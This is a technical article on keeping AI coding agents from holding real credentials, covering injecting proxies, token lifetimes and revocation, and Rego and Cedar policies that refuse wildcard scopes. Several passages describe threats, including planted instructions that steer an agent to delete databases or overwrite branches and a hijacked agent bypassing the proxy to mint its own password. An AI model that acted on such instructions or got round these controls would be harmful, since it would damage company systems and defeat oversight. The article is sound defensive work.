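Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run in the cloud, with a new virtual machine for each session. The developer's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*. Inside the machine, git, the program that synchronises code with GitHub, uses a separate credential to log in to a proxy. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the proxy verifies this credential and the contents of the git operation before it attaches the real GitHub token.

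The proxy accepts a push only to the session's current working branch, a separate line of changes within a repository. Requests to GitHub's programming interface can reach only repositories that the developer attached to the session. If the agent follows a planted instruction to overwrite the main branch, the proxy can refuse the push even if the developer's own credential would permit it. A request for a GitHub installation token can specify repositories and permissions but not a branch, so the proxy adds a limit that minting a token can't provide.

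A developer can undo much of this protection by putting a real token in the variable `GH_TOKEN`. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that this variable normally contains the words `proxy-injected` instead of a token. A real token passes into the machine unchanged, and any command the agent runs can read it. Google's Gemini API can also give the agent a dummy token and have a proxy swap in the real one, according to *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026).

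Lynch and Panchal describe a different arrangement in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, with a tool server between the agent and the database. When a user called Bob logs in, the agent exchanges his token for one that identifies both Bob and the agent, and sends it to the tool server. The server uses that token to log in to Vault, HashiCorp's credential store, which looks up the policy for Bob's groups and generates a temporary database username and password. The tool server runs the query and returns the result, so the agent never has the password.

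This pattern limits the agent to Bob's permissions, which may be much wider than the task requires. In Lynch and Panchal's sample exchange, the agent requests `Products.Read`, but the sample token permits deleting, listing, reading and writing, and lasts about 85 minutes. The sample rule for logging in to Vault checks that the token is meant for the tool server and names the right agent. The agent's own copy of the token passes both checks, so a hijacked agent with a network connection to Vault could log in and collect a database password itself. The company has to block that connection.

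### Where proxies go wrong

A proxy that attaches a credential to any request is a confused deputy. Suppose it holds the credential that administers all four databases, and a planted log line persuades the agent to delete production. The proxy adds the credential and the database service carries out the deletion, even though the agent never held the credential. Kenney and colleagues' threat ratings, on a scale up to 25, reflect this weakness. They judge that their product cuts the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but cuts the risk from a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

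Thakker's remedy is to give each agent its own identity and the least privilege it needs, and to give the proxy a fixed list of destinations. The list stops the proxy from sending the credential to an attacker's server, but it doesn't stop the deletion, because the database service is on the list. Preventing the deletion requires a narrower credential behind the proxy or a check on each call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a strict version called SUDP, in which the holder of the credential carries out only the operation the user approved.

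Even an approved service can expose the credential, for example by returning an error message that repeats the request's headers, including the one the proxy added. Docker's *Manage credentials*, which documents a sandbox on the developer's own computer, describes a proxy that searches the response for any custom secret it inserted, including some encoded forms, and masks it. Docker warns that this can miss a secret that the service splits across several fields.

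A shared credential makes it hard to tell which agent acted when investigating an incident. If agent-17 and another agent both reach the databases through one account, the database log lists every restart under that account. Giving each agent or task its own credential solves this. Lynch and Panchal warn that Vault's rotated accounts can make it unclear who acted because several sessions may share them, whereas credentials generated on demand distinguish users. They also attach one identifier to a request as it passes through the web application, the agent, the tool server and Vault, so an investigator can match the logs.

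Short lifetimes achieve little if the agent also has a refresh token, which Thakker calls "a long-lived secret by another name". The proxy should keep the refresh token or, as in Hartman's design, issue none. If a client without its own login must hold a refresh token, DPoP can tie it to the client's key. Docker's proxy normally keeps these tokens out of the sandbox, but an optional setting passes the real ones through. Thakker also warns against forwarding the caller's token from one service to the next, since a thief could take it at any of them. Exchanging the token at each step avoids this if each new token is valid only for the next service.

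Thakker argues that a vault on the agent's own machine only moves the secret. An agent that can read the vault's files or memory can take everything in it. Hartman's design is therefore as secure on a single workstation as in a data centre only if something on the workstation isolates the agent. Docker runs the agent in a sandbox and stores the secrets outside it, normally in the operating system's keychain. On Linux machines without a keychain service, it stores them in a file that any program with read permission can open. Keeping the secrets on a separate machine that the agent can reach only through the proxy is safer.

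The agent may also bypass the proxy, as the PocketOS agent could have done with the token it found on disk. Hartman recommends blocking direct network connections from the agent to the protected services and keeping the vault out of its reach. He also recommends log monitoring, which can reveal a bypass. He accepts that blocking is difficult on shared development machines. This makes it even more important to delete old keys from those machines.

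Finally, a proxy concentrates authority, because its vault contains all the keys that a thief might otherwise have to search many machines to find. Hartman cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds keys for many AI providers, as a warning. Separating the policy engine from the minting component and limiting what each stored credential can do both help. A company can also run separate proxies for production and development, so that a break-in at one doesn't expose both.

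Concentration also makes outages more serious, though running several copies of the proxy reduces that risk. Hartman recognises that if every copy fails, staff under pressure to keep working may create unofficial ways around the proxy. He therefore provides an emergency procedure that two people must authorise and that bypasses only the policy engine. The bypass expires after 30 minutes by default, the log still records what happens, and the company must review each use afterwards. The procedure can't help if the vault is down, so the company also needs a tested way to restore the vault.

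## How long a credential should last

A credential should last about as long as the task it serves. How closely a company can match the two depends on how quickly it can cancel a credential early, which lifetimes its platforms offer, and what happens when a task runs over.

### Exposure after a theft

A stolen credential works until it expires or until somebody revokes it, whichever comes first:

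*exposure = min(remaining lifetime, time until revocation)*

Suppose the agent takes two minutes to restart the staging database, and a thief is equally likely to copy its token at any moment during the restart. On average, he copies it after one minute, when a 15-minute token has 14 minutes left and a 3-minute token has two. A static key works until somebody revokes it.

| Credential | Nobody revokes it | Revocation a day after the theft | Revocation 5 minutes after the theft |
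|---|---|---|---|
| 3-minute token | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 15-minute token | 14 minutes | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 60-minute token | 59 minutes | 59 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Static key | No limit | 24 hours | 5 minutes |

A 15-minute token expires even if nobody notices that it was stolen. A company that always revokes stolen credentials within five minutes of a theft is no worse off with a static key, but to do that it has to notice every theft.

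The calculation assumes that the thief steals the token while the task is running, but a token can also sit in a log after the task has ended. If the chance of theft is the same in every minute of the token's life, a longer lifetime gives the thief more time both to find the token and to use it. The expected exposure per token then grows with the square of the lifetime, so a cut from 15 minutes to three reduces it 25-fold instead of sevenfold.

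Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adds up the surplus lifetime across a company. The example has 100 agents running at once, two-minute tasks, 15-minute tokens and 1,000 cycles a day. Each token outlives its task by 13 minutes:

*100 × 1,000 × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes ≈ 21,667 hours a day*

This figure is calculated from assumed numbers and doesn't measure any attack. It also assumes every agent completes 1,000 tasks a day, which would take each one more than 33 hours unless its tasks overlapped. If the 1,000 tasks are the total for all 100 agents, the surplus falls to about 217 hours. Artis, in *Stop Credentialing Your AI Agents Like It's 2019*, assumes a 60-minute credential instead, which would raise the original figure to about 96,667 hours.

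Artis claims that credentials that expire when their task ends reduce the surplus to almost nothing. But the proposed default lifetime is five minutes, which on the same assumptions leaves a surplus of 5,000 hours a day unless something also cancels each token when its task ends.

### Expiry and revocation

A token can expire without anyone notifying the service that receives it, because the service can compare the expiry time with its own clock. However, the service has to be told about a revocation. The token in the running example is self-contained, meaning that the database service can verify it from its signature and contents without contacting the issuer. If Priya cancels the restart after one minute and the issuer marks the token as revoked, the service will still accept it for another four minutes.

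The security company ERNW examined this gap in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a stolen access token may keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens.

OAuth introspection is a standard way for a service to check with the issuer whether a token is still active. If the service checks on every request, revocation takes effect immediately, but each request has to wait for the issuer's response. Microsoft considers this too burdensome and doesn't offer introspection. A service could instead download a list of revoked tokens periodically, but a draft OAuth standard for such lists expired without adoption.

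AWS can't withdraw a temporary credential after issuing it, but it checks the credential's permissions at every request, so a company can remove those permissions instead (AWS, *Permissions for temporary security credentials*). The change may take a few minutes to work (AWS, *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*). AWS's built-in revocation option denies all requests from a role's sessions that began before the revocation (AWS, *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*). If 50 agents share the role `db-operator`, stopping one stolen session interrupts the other 49 agents until they obtain new sessions. If sessions last 15 minutes, this disruption may stop the stolen session only a few minutes before it would have expired.

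Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes a system that relies on revocation instead of short token lifetimes. Entra notifies participating services when an account is disabled, a password changes or an administrator revokes a user's refresh tokens. The services then reject that user's tokens before they expire. Because revocation is meant to be fast, these tokens can last up to 28 hours.

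ERNW found that 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens it could inspect supported the system. It measured revocation times on four of them, three times for each kind of event. SharePoint and Teams mostly rejected the token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Three measurements per event are too few for precise figures, but they show that revocation can be quick where a service supports it.

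The larger problem for agents is that the events concern users' accounts and don't include the end of a task. An unnoticed theft may not trigger an event either, and the thief could then have the token for more than a day. Only seven of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued tokens that long, and Insinuator describes a sign-in setting that restores the shorter lifetime. Event-driven revocation suits people who stay logged in all day, but for an agent with a two-minute task, expiry is simpler and covers undetected thefts.

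### What the platforms allow

Three large platforms offer these lifetimes, according to the current documentation from AWS, GitHub and Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes*:

| Credential | Minimum | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours, if the role allows it |
| GitHub installation token | Fixed | 1 hour | Fixed |
| Microsoft Entra access token | 10 minutes | 60 to 90 minutes, chosen at random | 1 day, or 28 hours with continuous access evaluation |

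None of these systems can issue a three-minute token. A thief who copies a one-hour GitHub installation token during a two-minute task has an average of 59 minutes left to use it. Microsoft's minimum is ten minutes, but customers can't configure token lifetimes for managed identities, which its cloud gives to running programs. An agent hosted there may well use a managed identity.

On AWS, the proxy can work around the minimum. AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents, and suggests time conditions as a further limit. In the running example, the proxy could add this condition to the statement that permits the restart:

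```
"Condition": {
  "DateLessThan": { "aws:CurrentTime": "2026-10-07T12:05:00Z" }
}
```

The credential remains valid for 15 minutes, but the session policy stops permitting the restart at 12:05. The company can therefore limit the permission to five minutes without revoking anything. The cutoff has to be in the policy when the proxy requests the session, so a task that misses it needs a new session.

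GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, comes closer to the ideal by giving each job its own token, which expires when the job finishes. GitHub limits the token to six hours on its own machines and 24 hours on a customer's. Jobs on a customer's machines can run for up to five days, and for those over 24 hours GitHub suggests a personal access token or another login method. A personal access token belongs to a user's account and can last much longer, so the longest jobs may use the kind of credential that the job token was meant to replace.

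### When a task outlives its token

A token that expires too early interrupts legitimate work. Scripts that retrieve tens or hundreds of thousands of items can outlast their token and receive a 401 error, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure AD Access Token Lifetimes and Long-running PowerShell Scripts* (2023) describes. An agent whose token expires while it is copying a database table by table could leave an incomplete copy.

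If a token can be renewed, its lifetime doesn't have to cover the slowest task. In Artis's design, the agent can renew a token before it expires, for the same scope or a narrower one. The broker logs each renewal and limits how many are allowed. If the agent later needs to take a snapshot as well, it has to make a new request. Hartman's stricter design doesn't allow renewals.

The limit on renewals matters as much as the lifetime. A five-minute token with up to 11 renewals can last an hour. An attacker who controls the agent can renew the token for as long as the broker allows, even if it is tied to a key. A company can set the lifetime slightly above the time a task normally takes and allow a few renewals for slow cases.

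Shorter lifetimes can also increase the load on the issuer. A thousand agents that work continuously need 1,000 tokens an hour if each token lasts an hour, but 12,000 if each lasts five minutes. If every two-minute task gets its own token, the issuer creates the same number with either lifetime. Microsoft randomises its default token lifetime to prevent hourly spikes in demand, according to its documentation as quoted in the forum thread *Lifetime Validation Expired*.

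Microsoft also tried shorter lifetimes as a general remedy and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". This objection is serious because Microsoft runs a very large issuer. But it tried them on applications such as email, which people use all day and which must keep renewing their access, whereas an agent with a two-minute task may never need to renew. By contrast, the UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* refuses to extend tokens for its own staff systems beyond one hour, because the ministry couldn't end a session early if somebody stole an eight-hour token.

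Clock differences set a practical lower limit on a token's lifetime. If the database service's clock runs four minutes fast and it allows no leeway, it will reject a three-minute token on arrival. Leeway fixes this but extends the exposure. Microsoft adds five minutes to the validity of tokens in SAML, an older login format. The same allowance would raise the mean exposure of a three-minute token from two minutes to seven, but that of a 15-minute token only from 14 to 19. *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing* (Artis, 2026) allows 30 seconds, which makes more sense for very short tokens but requires well-synchronised clocks.

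Finally, an issuer outage soon stops an agent with five-minute tokens, just as a failed proxy does, while an agent with a fresh one-hour token could work through a 20-minute outage. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Power Platform lists fewer token refreshes as a reason longer-lived tokens make services more resilient. AWS runs issuers in several regions, and a client that can't reach one can switch to another. The proxy needs to make that switch automatically, or a regional fault will stop every agent that depends on the proxy.

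### How common lasting credentials are

Between 26 May and 3 June 2026, 1Password, which sells password and credential management, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees of US companies with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half in software development. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that 40% of the developers give agents persistent access to systems or credentials, and that nobody revokes this access when the task is finished.

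The figure comes from an online survey in which about 500 developers described their own practice. It counts people, so it doesn't show what share of agents or credentials is affected. The company is building a credential broker, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The same survey gives some idea of the problems caused by lifetimes that are too long or too short. It asked about credentials for software in general, including agents, and 34% of respondents said their company had left some active for too long or failed to replace them. But 38% reported disruptions, outages or delays from credential problems such as expiry or revocation. One network administrator described a major outage that happened because an agent was using an expired credential and nobody knew. Shorter lifetimes would make such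 failures more common wherever renewal isn't automatic.

Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities, examined its customers' systems instead of asking people. Its paper *The Agentic Pulse* reports that 51% of the external actions of agentic chatbots, which are chatbots that users have connected to company data or services, use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. A hard-coded credential is one that somebody has written directly into the configuration. The company doesn't give the number of customers or chatbots, and customers who buy such a product may not be typical. Hard-coded keys usually work until someone replaces them, but the company didn't measure how long they lasted.

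Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, attributes the habit mainly to convenience. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, he says that many of these chatbots come from business users who know about passwords and API keys but not OAuth. His company also found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still had active access. A proxy that issues a credential only when a task begins would never have issued one to those chatbots.

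### What expiry can't stop

A short lifetime works best against a thief who finds a token in an old log or collects thousands of credentials to sort through later. It does little against an agent that misuses a live token. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with machine credentials, points out that such an agent can still leak data, follow planted instructions or take an unsafe action that its permissions allow.

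The company can't fix this by shortening the lifetime further, because a harmful request may take no longer than a legitimate one. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a three-minute token would leave time for 20 such deletions. To prevent them, the company has to limit what the token permits.

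## How a policy engine refuses a wildcard scope

A policy engine works out everything a token's scope permits and compares that with the task ceiling, the largest set of permissions that company policy allows for the task. The company sets this ceiling in advance. When Priya's agent has to restart the staging database, the ceiling contains only that action on that database.

The engine can reach its decision in six steps:

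1. Verify the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry. If the agent is still asking for a token, verify its signed request instead.
2. Split the scope field at the spaces. If the field is missing or empty, refuse.
3. Refuse any scope that contains an asterisk, unless the company has approved that exact scope.
4. Translate each scope into the pairs it permits, including any that come from a broad name such as `admin`. Refuse a scope that has no known translation.
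5. Remove the pairs that are in the task ceiling. If none remain, allow the token.
6. If any remain, deny the token, narrow it to the pairs inside the ceiling, or send the request to a person.

### The subset test

Each scope *s* stands for a set of pairs, *M(s)*. A token with several scopes permits everything that any of them permits:

*M(token) = M(s₁) ∪ M(s₂) ∪ … ∪ M(sₙ)*

If *C* is the task ceiling, the token passes only under this condition:

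*M(token) ≠ ∅ and M(token) ⊆ C*

In words, the token must permit at least one pair, and every pair it permits must be in the ceiling. The table shows how this test compares with a simple search for asterisks on the restart task.

| Scope in the token | Pairs permitted | Pairs outside the ceiling | Search for asterisks | Subset test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `db:staging:restart` | 1 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
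| `db:staging:*` | 5 | 4 | Refuses | Refuses |
| `db:*` | 20 | 19 | Refuses | Refuses |
| `admin` | 20 | 19 | Passes | Refuses |
| A list naming all 20 pairs | 20 | 19 | Passes | Refuses |

The search is only an approximation. It passes `admin` and the exhaustive list, although both permit the deletion of all four databases. It also refuses harmless scopes. If another task is to read all four databases, its ceiling contains four pairs. The scope `db:*:read` permits only those four, but the search refuses it. The search would also refuse `files:runbooks/*:read`, which gives read access to one folder of repair instructions. It is still a useful first check because it needs no translation table and makes developers write out the access they want.

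Translation is harder than comparison because scopes can include one another. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of an `admin` scope that includes `read`, and makes the server responsible for accounting for such hierarchies. Suppose the database service defines `operator` as restart and snapshot on every database, and `admin` as `operator` plus reading, writing and deleting. A translation table that records only what `admin` adds would miss eight of the 20 pairs that `admin` covers. The engine has to keep expanding each scope until it finds no further pairs.

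The table also has to match what the service does. If the service later adds deletion to `operator` and nobody updates the table, the engine will pass tokens that can delete databases. The Model Context Protocol's guidance lists changing a scope's meaning without a new version as a common mistake. A company can reduce the risk by generating the table from the service's definitions and refusing tokens whenever the table's version differs from the service's.

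Some services offer no scope narrow enough to pass. Zhou and Zhang observe that the Model Context Protocol and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which connects agents to one another, standardise only coarse scopes. If the database service offered only `db:read` and `db:admin`, every token that could restart staging would fail the test. The company would then have to keep the broad credential in the proxy and check each call there.

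### How a wildcard grows

An asterisk usually stands for whatever exists when the service checks a request. The number of pairs that `db:*` permits is therefore a product:

*databases × actions = 4 × 5 = 20*

If the company adds a payroll database, the same scope permits 25 pairs, even though nobody has changed the token or approved new access. If the service then adds an export action, the scope permits 30. A list of the original 20 pairs would still permit only those. This growth hardly matters for a five-minute token, but a role or a standing credential can last for years.

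A pattern can also match names that its author never considered. In patterns written in Cedar, a policy language described below, an asterisk matches any run of characters, including none. The pattern `staging*` therefore matches `staging`, but it would also match a database created later called `staging-payroll`.

Some tasks seem to need a wildcard. A nightly backup agent, for example, has to snapshot every database, including any added that day. The proxy can replace `db:*:snapshot` with a list of the databases that exist when it issues the token. If there are four databases, the agent gets four named permissions, and a database added later isn't covered until the next token. On AWS, the expanded list could exceed the 2,048-character limit on session policies, but the proxy can split a large task across several sessions.

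A list of names doesn't work when the names don't exist yet. For example, a test agent might create and delete temporary databases with random names. The company could approve `db:scratch-*:delete` for that agent, provided the company uses the prefix `scratch-` for nothing else. A sensible exception names a specific action, limits the asterisk to one part of the name, and has an owner and an expiry date. The engine should compare the requested scope with the approved one character by character, because an approved scope treated as a pattern could also match broader requests.

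### The rule in Rego

Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy engine, and Rego is the language for its rules. This rule checks a token for the restart task:

```
package tokens

ceiling := {"staging:restart"}

claims := payload if {
    [valid, _, payload] := io.jwt.decode_verify(input.token, {
        "cert": data.issuer_keys,
        "iss":  "https://auth.example.com/",
        "aud":  "https://databases.example.com/"
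    })
    valid == true
}

scopes := {s | some s in split(claims.scope, " ")}

pairs := {p | some s in scopes; some p in data.meaning[s]}

default allow := false

allow if {
    count(scopes) > 0
    every s in scopes {
        not contains(s, "*")
        data.meaning[s]
    }
    count(pairs - ceiling) == 0
}
```

The table `data.meaning` gives the pairs for each scope, so its entry for `admin` lists all 20. The expression `pairs - ceiling` leaves the elements of `pairs` that aren't in `ceiling`, as Open Policy Agent's *Assignment and Equality* defines it. If any condition inside `allow` fails, the default answer, false, applies.

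The function `io.jwt.decode_verify` checks a token's signature, expiry, issuer and audience. `io.jwt.decode` only reads the token, and Open Policy Agent's *Token Verification* warns against relying on it alone because anyone can write a token with any scope. The rule also has to name the issuer, because `io.jwt.decode_verify` otherwise accepts any issuer.

Without the line `count(scopes) > 0`, the rule would allow a forged token. If verification fails, `claims` and `claims.scope` have no value, but an expression in braces that builds a set always returns one, so `scopes` becomes an empty set. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, an `every` condition is true of an empty set. The empty set also has no pairs outside the ceiling, so every other condition would hold. The rule would also allow a genuine token that has no scope field.

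Rego also makes it easy to confuse "some" with "every". An author who wants to refuse `db:*` might write this:

```
allow if {
    some s in scopes
    s != "db:*"
}
```

The condition is true if any scope differs from `db:*`, so a token with the scopes `db:staging:restart db:*` passes. The Open Policy Agent documentation describes the same mistake in a rule meant to ban an application by name.

### The same rule in Cedar

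Cedar is a policy language that AWS developed, and its current guide covers version 4.5. A Cedar request asks whether a principal (here the agent) may take an action on a resource in a given context. The language has no operator for splitting a string, so the proxy has to verify the token and translate its scopes before it calls Cedar. It then passes the original scope string and the resulting set of pairs as context:

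```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"agent-17",
    action == Action::"useToken",
    resource == Service::"databases"
)
when {
    ["staging:restart"].containsAny(context.pairs) &&
    ["staging:restart"].containsAll(context.pairs)
};

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"useToken",
    resource
)
unless {
    context has scope &&
    !(context.scope like "*\**")
};
```

AWS's *Built-in operators for Verified Access policies* shows that `containsAll` takes two sets. Here it tests whether the ceiling contains every pair in the token. An empty set would pass that test, so the `containsAny` line requires at least one pair. In the pattern `"*\**"`, the outer asterisks match any characters and `\*` matches a literal asterisk. The second policy therefore forbids any token whose scope field is missing or contains an asterisk. The proxy must still refuse unknown scope names itself, because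 a name with no translation would be missing from the set.

Three tokens give these results:

| Scope in the token | Rego `allow` | Cedar `permit` | Cedar `forbid` | Cedar decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `db:staging:restart` | true | Applies | Doesn't apply | Allow |
| `db:*` | false | Doesn't apply | Applies | Deny |
| `admin` | false | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Deny |

The asterisk check works in Cedar only because OAuth puts all the scopes in one string. Cedar's `like` operator compares a single string with a pattern and doesn't work on sets. The Cedar proposal *Add basic all? and any? operators* would let a policy apply `like` to each element of a set.

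### When no rule matches or a rule fails

Cedar denies `db:*` and `admin` for different reasons. It denies `admin` implicitly, because no policy permits it, which AWS calls default deny. It denies `db:*` explicitly, because a `forbid` policy applies, and a `forbid` always overrides a `permit`. If a colleague later adds a `permit` that lets every agent use any token, Cedar will allow `admin` but still deny `db:*`. A company that never wants agents to delete the production database should therefore write a `forbid` policy for that action as well as leaving it out of every ceiling.

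Default deny also offers little protection if the software comes with a broad `permit`. Keycard, a service that evaluates Cedar policies before it issues access, has a default policy that lets every authenticated user reach every resource until the customer changes it.

The engine also has to return a safe decision when a rule can't run. A system fails closed if an error leads to a denial, and fails open if it leads to access. Cedar skips any policy that causes an error and decides using the others. This is safe for a `permit` but dangerous for a `forbid`. The second policy above, written with `unless`, denies a token that has no scope field. With the more obvious condition `when { context.scope like "*\**" }`, that token would cause an error, Cedar would skip the `forbid`, and any broad `permit` elsewhere could let the token through.

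Cedar's designers decided against denying every request whenever a policy has an error, because an application with 100 working policies could suddenly refuse all its users if the 101st was faulty. Their default is reasonable for a photo-sharing site, but a proxy that issues database credentials should probably accept the outage. Cedar lists any errors in its response, so the proxy can deny a request whenever that list isn't empty. Cedar also has an optional validator that finds most such errors before a policy goes live.

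Rego has a similar weakness. When a built-in function fails, its result is normally undefined, and the rule that depends on it produces nothing. An `allow` rule then fails closed, but a `deny` rule fails open. In one example from Open Policy Agent, a rule rejects users based on their location and includes their username in the error message. If the request has no username, the rule returns no denial, even for a user whose location should be rejected. Rego's newer string syntax avoids this by printing a placeholder for the missing value, and a strict mode makes function errors stop the evaluation. A caller that uses strict mode must treat a missing answer as a denial.

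### Tokens the engine can't read

The subset test needs a scope, but the engine can't get one from every token. It can't read an opaque token, and a readable token may have no scope field. Only a party with the key can read an encrypted token, and Open Policy Agent's token functions don't support encrypted tokens.

In each case the engine has to find the scope elsewhere or refuse the token. If the proxy minted the token, the proxy's log contains the scope. Otherwise the engine can ask the issuer through OAuth introspection, which also shows whether the token is still active. If the issuer doesn't answer or returns no scope, the engine should refuse the token. Guessing the scope from the token's name or purpose would be unsafe, as the web-domain token at PocketOS shows.

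An API key often has no scope that the engine can look up. The company may be able to find the key's permissions on the provider's settings page and record them in the translation table. If the key covers a whole account, the table should list everything in that account, and the key will fail the test for almost any task.

### Where the check can run

A company can run the subset test when it writes a policy, when the proxy issues a token, or when a token arrives at a service. A check on a new policy can find a role that permits `db:*` before any agent uses it. A check at issuance keeps the proxy from creating the broad token, so no one can steal it. A check on arrival also covers tokens that never came through the proxy, such as the one at PocketOS.

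The company controls its own proxy, but it usually can't add rules to a database service that another firm runs. It can instead send all requests to that service through the proxy and check the tokens there. Strata's *OPA Authorization* describes a product with two Rego policies, one that checks the scopes a client requests at login and one that evaluates every tool call an agent makes. AWS also offers tool-call checks in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for agents. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a Cedar condition there can refer to both the OAuth token and the parameters of the tool call.

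The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires servers to check a token's audience when it arrives, but this check doesn't limit the token's scope. The protocol's security guidance separately warns servers not to treat a token's scopes as sufficient without their own authorisation logic.

### Comparing whole policies

Listing the pairs works for 20 but not for a large company's policies, which may contain patterns, time limits and conditions on users. A pattern such as `staging*` matches infinitely many possible names. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can compare such policies without listing every request. It takes the new policy and the ceiling and looks for a counterexample:

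*Is there a request r such that policy(r) is true and ceiling(r) is false?*

If the solver finds a request that the new policy allows but the ceiling forbids, it returns that request as a counterexample, which shows the policy's author what the policy wrongly permits. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the policy is within the ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling for a task names all 20 pairs, and a developer writes a policy that permits `db:*`. A list of the existing pairs would show that the policy and the ceiling are equal. A solver that treats database names as arbitrary strings would instead return a counterexample, such as reading a database called `payroll`. No such database exists yet, but the policy would permit access to it as soon as somebody created it.

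AWS's Zelkova translates AWS permission policies into logical formulas and passes them to solvers. IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service that uses Zelkova, can check whether a changed policy grants any access that a reference policy doesn't. If the reference policy is the task ceiling, this check applies the subset test to a whole policy. Cedar has open-source analysis tools that compare sets of Cedar policies in a similar way.

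This kind of analysis restricts what a policy language can offer. The proposal to let Cedar policies test each element of a set leaves out the `in` operator because analysing it takes a lot of computation. Rego allows more operations, including the string splitting in the rule above, but rules that use them are harder to translate into a formula.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how far a policy exceeds its ceiling. Model counting, a related technique, calculates how many requests satisfy a formula. In the running example, `db:staging:*` exceeds the ceiling by four pairs and `db:*` by 19, so a company with many faulty policies might fix `db:*` first. Zhou and Zhang argue that tests of agent access control should examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what an agent did. The count is one way to measure those effects, but it gives every pair the same weight, so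 a policy with four extra permissions to read development scores worse than one with a single extra permission to delete production, even though the second policy is worse.

Solvers are most useful when somebody changes a policy, because a developer can wait for the result. For each token, the engine can compare sets instead, which is simpler.

### The Model Context Protocol's two instructions

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists wildcard scopes such as `*`, `all` and `full-access` as a common mistake. It describes an attacker who gets a token with `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*` from a log or a program's memory. The token has those scopes because the server advertised every scope it offered and the client requested them all. The guidance also warns that revoking such a token disrupts every workflow that uses it, and that one broad scope in a log hides what the user wanted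 to do.

But when the server names no scopes, the protocol's fallback is to request every scope the server advertises, which produces exactly this token if the list is long. The protocol's justification is that the client is unfamiliar with the service and that a single request spares the user repeated prompts. The protocol relies on the authorisation server and the user to narrow that request.

That justification is weak for agents. The user often knows no better than the client which scopes a task needs, and the guidance warns that people decline consent screens that list too many. When an agent runs overnight, there may be nobody to look at the screen. The approach works only if the advertised list is short, and the guidance recommends starting with low-risk scopes for discovery and reading, such as `mcp:tools-basic`.

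The server can avoid the problem by naming a scope when it first refuses a request, as the Model Context Protocol recommends:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="db:staging:restart"
```

The client should then request that scope instead of the full list. The agent can request more later if needed, but under the guidance, the client asks for its earlier scopes again along with the new ones, so a token can accumulate permissions over a long session. The policy engine should compare the combined scope with the ceiling each time, because an earlier permission may belong to a task that has already finished.

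### Refusing or narrowing

Instead of refusing a request for `db:*`, an engine could issue a token for only the permissions within the ceiling. OAuth allows this, and under the protocol's guidance, servers should accept tokens with fewer scopes than the client requested. Narrowing the scope keeps the agent working, which matters for clients that can't choose scopes themselves. If the ceiling contains only the staging restart, the agent gets the same permission as if it had requested only that.

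The result is worse when the ceiling is loose. Suppose a maintenance task has a ceiling of eight pairs, restart and snapshot on all four databases, and today's job is to restart staging. An agent that requests `db:staging:restart` gets one pair, while an agent that requests `db:*` gets all eight after narrowing. Developers would learn that the broadest request always works and returns the most access, so they would have no reason to write a precise one. Narrowing also hides the faulty client, because the job succeeds and nobody investigates.

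Refusal is therefore the better default for wildcards and names such as `admin`. The engine can return the scope that the operation needs, so that a correctly written client can try again at once, and it can log the refusal so that somebody can fix the client. A client that keeps sending `db:*` will stop working, which is a problem during a migration. A company could first log the requests it would have refused, then enforce the rule once most clients have changed.

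Narrowing makes more sense when the agent names its permissions and one of them lies outside the ceiling. If it requests restart on staging and on production, the engine can grant only the first. If the extra permission may be legitimate, such as a snapshot of staging before the restart, a person should decide whether to grant it. They can do that in a few seconds, whereas approving `db:*` would require them to consider 20 permissions and any that the company adds later.

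## How to decide what a task needs

A policy engine can refuse `db:*`, but somebody still has to work out that the task needs `db:staging:restart`. The subset test doesn't help with this, because it takes the task ceiling as given.

Whoever sets the limit on a task's permissions can make two kinds of error. An over-grant gives the task a permission it doesn't need, which an attacker can then use by stealing the credential or planting an instruction for the agent. An under-grant withholds a permission the task does need, so the task fails or has to wait. A fair test of any method has to count both errors, because a method can avoid either one entirely by granting everything or nothing.

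Four methods are in use or under study. For the restart of the staging database, they would work like this:

| Method | Where the permissions come from | What Priya's agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | The job that the agent or its user does | Eight pairs, under the role `db-operator` |
| Prediction | The text of the ticket | One pair, if the prediction is right |
| Reconstruction | The calls in the agent's plan | One pair, if the plan contains only the restart |
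| Step-up | The calls that the service refuses | Reading staging at first, then restarting it |

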